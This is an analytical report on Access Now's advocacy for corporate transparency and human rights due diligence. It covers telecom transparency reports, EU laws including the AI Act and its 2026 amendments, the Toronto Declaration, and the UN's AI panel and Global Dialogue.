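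Access Now's *Transparency Reporting Index* listed 85 companies in November 2024, but fewer still report, because Access Now keeps inactive companies on the list. Kickstarter and Medium, for instance, have figures only for 2015. Access Now's 2019 post *Going dark* warned that only 12 of 70 companies had published a report every year since their first, but it also put the share that failed to report continuously at 15.71%, or 11 companies. These figures contradict each other, so the post is weak evidence of how widespread the lapses were.

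### Does disclosure change what companies do?

There is some evidence, mostly indirect, that public reporting changes what companies do. Ross describes a company, which she does not name, that collected and retained less user data partly because government demands were growing broader. She credits the records that companies keep for transparency reports with making this kind of change easier. After sharp criticism, Verizon promised to notify customers of requests for their data where the law allows. In Colombia, Mexico and Peru, none of the internet providers in a 2015 survey published figures on government requests. EFF (2019) reported that the larger global companies were publishing them by 2019, and credited local press attention. This is good evidence that public comparison leads companies to disclose more, but not that they handed over less data.

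Ballard and Parsons assessed the reports of 13 telecom companies in Canada, Britain and the United States. They left it to future research to test whether good reports made companies or governments more accountable.

Rankings can't settle it either, because they mostly score what companies publish. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2026), the average score of 12 large telecom companies rose from 29 out of 100 in 2022 to 34 in 2026. Most of the gains came from disclosures about governance, such as board oversight, with much less progress where users face direct harm. Only three companies committed to push back against inappropriate shutdown orders, and only MTN committed to notify the users affected. MTN came second overall despite the missing Iranian figures. Telenor's disclosures on shutdowns and government demands were better than those of many competitors, yet its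 handovers in Myanmar came to light through legal action.

Companies can also stop reporting whenever they like. In 2024 X, formerly Twitter, removed old transparency reports going back to 2011. Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2025) reports that X complied with more government demands under Elon Musk, and that its transparency fell further than any other company's in the ranking's history. Half of the 14 big technology companies in the ranking published no figures on government demands for user data.

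Micek and Access Now have used the rankings to press companies directly. *Access Now sends digital rights demands to 10 tech and telco chairs* (Micek and Gilbert, 2016) describes one such effort. By August 2016, 12 of the 16 companies in the first ranking had responded publicly. In 2025 Access Now wrote to all 14 companies in the new ranking, and by 20 October only Meta and Microsoft had replied. The comparison is rough because the two groups of companies differ, but it suggests that companies worry less about a low score than they once did.

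Some companies told a GNI meeting that they rarely hear from civil society after they publish their reports, while advocates said they still use the figures in research and lawsuits. According to Ross, the Pakistani digital rights group Bolo Bhi relies on them in court cases challenging officials' misuse of their power over technology companies. In such cases, the figures may help restrain a government even if the company does not change its practices.

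### What EU law requires

By 2019 Access Now no longer thought voluntary reporting was enough and wanted governments to require reports. The EU's Digital Services Act now partly does this. Online services above a certain size must publish a report on content moderation at least once a year, including the number of orders they received from authorities in EU countries to act against illegal content or provide information about users. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year, assess the risks they pose to fundamental rights and undergo independent audits.

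The Act also provides some of what Micek and Landale wanted from a grievance mechanism. A platform must explain why it removed a post or suspended an account, and let the user challenge the decision free of charge. But the Act does not require companies to report orders from governments outside the EU, so it would not have exposed what Telenor gave the junta. Ross found that mandatory reports seemed to weaken support for voluntary reporting inside some companies and to strengthen a culture of transparency in others.

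The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, in force since 2023, applies well beyond the technology sector. It requires large companies to report how they affect people and the environment, as well as the financial risks they face. Ranking Digital Rights thinks the directive may partly explain why telecom companies in Africa, Asia and Latin America now disclose more about governance. In 2025 the EU postponed the duty for companies that had not yet started reporting. In early 2026 it limited the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in annual turnover.

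The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 goes further by regulating conduct. Companies must look for human rights harm in their own operations, subsidiaries and supply chains, try to prevent or end it, accept complaints, and provide remedy for harm they caused alone or jointly. The EU has cut this law back too, so it now covers only companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in turnover, which need not comply until July 2029. The EU also dropped a common rule on civil liability, so whether victims can win damages will depend on national law.

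Europe's largest telecom companies are big enough to remain covered by the directive. But it applies to only a few activities after a product leaves the company, such as distribution and transport. If a government uses a company's cloud service to spy on people, the directive will usually not require the company to do anything about it.

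## AI companies, the EU AI Act and the United Nations, from 2018

AI systems often do harm after the developer has sold them, when a police force, employer or welfare office uses them to make decisions about people. Access Now has argued since 2018 that developers should look for this harm before release and keep looking afterwards. Micek has made few public statements on AI under his own name. The demands on AI developers and EU legislators come from Access Now and colleagues who spoke for it. Micek's own role is easier to document at the UN.

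### The Toronto Declaration

Access Now and Amnesty International led the drafting of the Toronto Declaration and launched it at RightsCon on 16 May 2018. Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation endorsed it the same day. The declaration deals with discrimination by machine learning systems, which use patterns learned from data to make predictions or decisions.

The full text, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, divides human rights due diligence into three steps. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants would first check whether its training data came from employers who mostly hired men. It would also look for indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral rule, such as lowering scores for gaps in employment, puts one group at a disadvantage. The company should consult affected groups and independent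 experts.

The company then corrects the data and the model, and submits the system to an outside audit if there is a significant risk of abuse. It keeps testing after release because mistakes can reinforce themselves. For example, if employers hire only the applicants whom the software ranks highly, later data will contain no evidence that the others could have done the job. The company also discloses the risks it found and what it did about them, and makes sure that people who suffered discrimination learn of it and can challenge the decision.

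Under the Declaration, a company should not deploy a system in a context where the risk is too high or the company can't reduce it. This resembles the Telco Action Plan's advice to stay out of countries with egregious restrictions. But the Declaration sets no threshold for "too high", and the company makes the first assessment itself. The Declaration also suggests publishing samples of training data, without explaining how to do this when the data is about real people.

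At the launch, Access Now (2018) described the Declaration as a "legally binding" ethics framework. That is too strong for companies, which have only a "responsibility" under the Declaration, as they do under the UN Guiding Principles.

### Impact assessments for AI

In October 2022 Access Now published *Human rights impact assessments for AI*, research it had commissioned. Nonnecke and Dawson (2022) found that governments and companies were adopting "algorithmic impact assessments" without agreeing on what they should cover. Most guidance reserved these assessments for high-risk systems. If developers could rate the risk of their own systems, some might understate it to avoid oversight.

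The timing of an assessment also matters. Facebook commissioned a human rights impact assessment of its role in Myanmar after the worst harm had happened. Sidewalk Labs, an affiliate of Google's parent company, commissioned an assessment of more than 50 digital services proposed for a Toronto "smart city" project before the project was confirmed. Nonnecke and Dawson credited this early assessment with strengthening the project's human rights safeguards. But the final report never became public, and Sidewalk Labs later abandoned the project, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the assessment made.

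Studies like the one in Toronto need a lot of fieldwork, and Nonnecke and Dawson thought them too expensive for small projects. They suggested lighter versions, together with continued monitoring, because an AI system can change after release. They wanted certain problems to trigger an independent audit, and people affected to be able to report harm and prompt an official investigation. In *Why we need human rights impact assessments for AI*, Access Now also demanded that the results be public. It gave the example of a Dutch tax authority algorithm for detecting benefits fraud, which led to false accusations against thousands of people, many of them from minorities or on low incomes.

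These proposals suit a single-purpose system better than a general model that can write code, screen job applicants or summarise police files. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), to which Access Now belongs, wants assessments of both the underlying models and the applications built on them. The developer of a general model can test for common kinds of discrimination, but it can't consult everyone its customers' products will affect, so those customers have to do some of the assessment.

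### Joining and leaving the Partnership on AI

In 2019 Access Now also tried to influence AI companies by joining the Partnership on AI, a group that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other large companies had founded in 2016 to develop good practice. On joining, Access Now wrote that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and that binding safeguards must accompany them. It hoped to contribute research and policies that companies would use in their everyday work.

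Access Now resigned from the Partnership on 13 October 2020. Its resignation letter complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and said Access Now had not found that the Partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and concluded that the Partnership's work could not be reconciled with that position.

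Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, responded in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020) that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years and that changing an industry takes time. She cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a challenge to detect deepfakes as evidence of progress, but declined to name the companies involved in some of the Partnership's other work. The Partnership had no position on facial recognition because it chose its issues case by case, based on where it could have the most effect.

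Lyons had a point about time, since Access Now left after about a year. But more time would probably not have settled the disagreement over facial recognition, because Amazon and Microsoft were both members and sold it. The two companies paused sales to US police in June 2020, during mass protests against racism and police violence. The timing suggests that public pressure had more to do with the pause than the Partnership did. The Partnership could still oppose a particular use of AI, as it had with algorithms that help decide whether to jail people before trial.

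### What Access Now wanted from the EU AI Act

By early 2021 Access Now was urging the EU to regulate AI "on the basis of rights, not risks". It feared that a risk-based law would leave companies to assess systems they had a commercial interest in. Later that year it joined more than 110 other organisations in making a set of demands. Access Now's *The EU Needs An Artificial Intelligence Act That Protects Fundamental Rights* called for a longer list of banned uses, a way to update every risk category, and duties for organisations that use high-risk systems.

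The Act the EU adopted in 2024 is still based on risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, but most of its duties concern high-risk systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, essential services, policing, migration and the courts, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices. The developer must manage risks, keep technical records and show through a "conformity assessment" that the system meets the Act's requirements. Public bodies and some private companies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems, which meets part of the 2021 demand.

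Daniel Leufer of Access Now called the Act "a victory for industry and police", according to Common Dreams. Access Now's *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* (2024) objected that the Act failed to ban the most dangerous uses and exempted police and migration authorities from transparency requirements. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition's *A dangerous precedent* (2024) added that large migration databases would not have to comply until 2030 and that the Act overlooked exports of banned AI. A European developer could therefore comply with the Act while selling abroad a system that it may not sell at home, ignoring the Guiding Principles, which apply wherever it operates.

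### The 2026 amendments

The Act also lets a developer decide that its system poses no significant risk, even if the system's use is on the high-risk list. The developer is then exempt from the high-risk duties but must register its decision in a public EU database. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping this registration duty as part of the "AI Omnibus", a set of amendments meant to simplify the Act.

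Access Now's *A call to EU legislators*, which more than 50 organisations signed in February 2026, asked legislators to keep the duty to register exemptions in a database. Without the database, the signatories argued, authorities would not know how many companies had exempted themselves, or whether one country had thousands of exemptions and another only a few. They also argued that careful developers could lose business to competitors that quietly opted out, and that people affected by a system would lack the information to challenge its exemption. The Commission estimated that dropping the duty would save each company about €100.

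Legislators restored the duty to register in the provisional deal of May 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. Access Now still opposed the amendments as a whole and, with Amnesty International and other groups, urged the EU to reject them. Their statement, Amnesty International's *EU* (2026), called the EU a "champion in a race to the bottom". The EU adopted the amendments anyway, and they took effect on 27 July 2026.

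The Act now applies in stages, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026):

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties |
| December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August |
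| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into products |

Supporters of lighter rules mainly cite competitiveness and practicality. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presented the changes as a way to give companies legal certainty and room to innovate. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reported a more specific reason, that delays in setting up technical standards, national authorities and assessment procedures had made compliance harder than expected.

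Late standards are a good reason to postpone the duties that depend on them, since a developer will struggle to prove that it meets an unfinished standard. They are not a reason to drop registration, which requires only information that the company already has. The delay also means that people whom employers or welfare offices assess with AI must wait another 16 months for the Act's main protections. But "race to the bottom" is a one-sided description of the amendments, which also added a ban and gave the EU's AI Office wider supervisory powers.

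### Tencent and the Global Digital Compact

In 2020 the UN planned to use an online platform from Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, for its 75th anniversary, but then backed away from the partnership. About a week after the press reported the UN's retreat, Access Now and other groups published an open letter asking it to be transparent about such deals and to assess their effects on human rights first. The letter came too late to have caused the retreat, though earlier criticism may have.

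In Access Now's *U.N. backs down on partnership with Tencent*, Micek said companies that benefit from association with the UN must promote privacy and free expression and "open up to public scrutiny". He also warned that a partnership could give the impression, intended or not, that the company was uniquely placed to influence the discussion. He wanted safeguards for users who already risked censorship or reprisals.

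Micek was talking about online platforms, but the argument readily applies to AI. The UN cannot regulate Tencent, but it can decide whether to be its customer and on what terms. By 2024 Access Now wanted the UN to require human rights due diligence whenever its agencies bought or adopted new technology. This requirement would miss some tools. Access Now's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes research from March 2026 on AI tools that enter humanitarian organisations without going through procurement checks.

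UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, in September 2024. It led to two new UN bodies on AI, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Micek's Access Now page lists a joint civil society brief from the negotiations, a guide to the Compact and a joint statement on how to carry it out, though he may not have written them.

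### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

Access Now sent the UN its proposals for both bodies on 20 February 2025. The submission also appears on Micek's page but names no author. Laura O'Brien had presented the main points at a UN consultation on 18 February, and Access Now's *Oral statement* (2025) lists Micek as a contact.

Access Now (2025) wanted the panel to collect scientific evidence on AI's effects, from the social as well as the natural sciences, and to make no policy recommendations. It said members should come from different regions and fields and be free of political influence. It wanted the UN to invite nominations publicly, publish its rules on conflicts of interest and let an independent committee choose the members. It also said the panel should report at least twice a year and hold consultations every quarter.

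Access Now proposed a narrow role for the Dialogue under the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's existing meeting for governments, companies and civil society. It said participants should use the Dialogue to share information and discuss due diligence and redress, but not to make policy recommendations. It also wanted people to be able to take part online, with protection against reprisals.

In one confused request, Access Now asked the panel to carry out human rights due diligence and impact assessments, but also to limit itself to gathering and consolidating evidence. Due diligence is a company's own work and depends on access to its plans, data and staff. A panel of outside scientists could not do that work for companies, though it could judge how well they do it.

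In August 2025 the General Assembly set up both bodies in resolution 79/325. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The UN held an open call for candidates, and the Secretary-General proposes the members for the General Assembly to appoint. The panel's yearly summary report should inform policy without prescribing it. These arrangements met Access Now's requests for an open call and a panel that makes no recommendations, but not its requests for reports twice a year and an independent selection committee.

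The Dialogue is further from what Access Now wanted. According to CCG and GNI (2026), the resolution makes human rights one of seven themes instead of the basis for the whole mandate. The first session took place in Geneva in July 2026, separately from the Internet Governance Forum. Two months earlier, the Global Digital Rights Coalition had suggested using the Forum's December 2026 meeting to review the first session and prepare the second.

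The coalition's submission of May 2026 also departs from Access Now's 2025 request for a Dialogue without recommendations. In it, the coalition "strongly" advised the Dialogue to recommend "red lines", meaning uses of AI that governments should prohibit because they violate human rights law, and to develop guidelines on due diligence. Access Now had asked the UN to define such prohibited uses in 2024, so its 2025 request looks like the exception. Access Now may have wanted to stop the new forum from duplicating older ones.

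Franco Giandana Gigena, a policy analyst at Access Now, spoke at the Dialogue on 7 July 2026. According to Access Now's *Oral statement* (2026), he asked for AI development to be open enough for countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America to build their own expertise, and encouraged those regions and middle powers to pool resources. He supported binding rules on AI and digital surveillance, and called for a halt to AI tools that facilitate violations of human rights or the laws of war. He said AI "is a governable technology", but that a handful of companies were putting its acceleration ahead of everything else. He did not mention due diligence or the Guiding Principles, so the statement was more about what governments should do than about how companies should behave in the meantime.

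Access Now also wants these forums to spend their time on present harms. Its 2024 article dismissed "science fiction risks that will never materialize" and accused groups focused on AI's existential risks of drawing attention away from surveillance and online abuse. It gave no evidence that these risks will never materialize, and regulators can work on both kinds of risk. The coalition's more moderate 2026 submission criticises a "narrow focus on 'AI safety'" but also cites the work of national AI safety institutes to support red lines.

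### What the UN can do without binding companies

Neither UN body can order a company to do anything. The panel reports evidence, and the Dialogue's co-chairs produce a summary. CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design* reports that another coalition warned the UN against merely symbolic advisory bodies. Access Now has made similar criticisms elsewhere. It left the Partnership on AI partly because companies had changed so little, and after the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, it criticised a new coalition on sustainable AI for lacking both binding force and money.

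There is still a reasonable case for taking part in the Dialogue, because governments attend it and, unlike the Partnership's members, can turn an agreed standard into law. The Guiding Principles did not bind companies in 2011 either, but the EU later wrote parts of them into its due diligence directive. That took 13 years, and the EU then narrowed the directive, which is a discouraging precedent when AI developers release new models every few months. Small organisations also have to divide their staff among several overlapping UN processes, a problem the Global Digital Rights Coalition itself raised.

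The UN human rights office may be able to reach developers sooner. It has set up a Digital Human Rights Advisory Service, and Access Now wants governments to fund the office to work more with companies that develop AI. Advice on due diligence would be most useful during product design, when a developer can still easily change the training data or drop a feature. Nonnecke and Dawson likewise favoured assessments at the earliest stages. But companies can ignore the advice, and those that ask for it probably already take human rights seriously. To influence the others, Access Now still needs legislators, or large customers willing to refuse a product.
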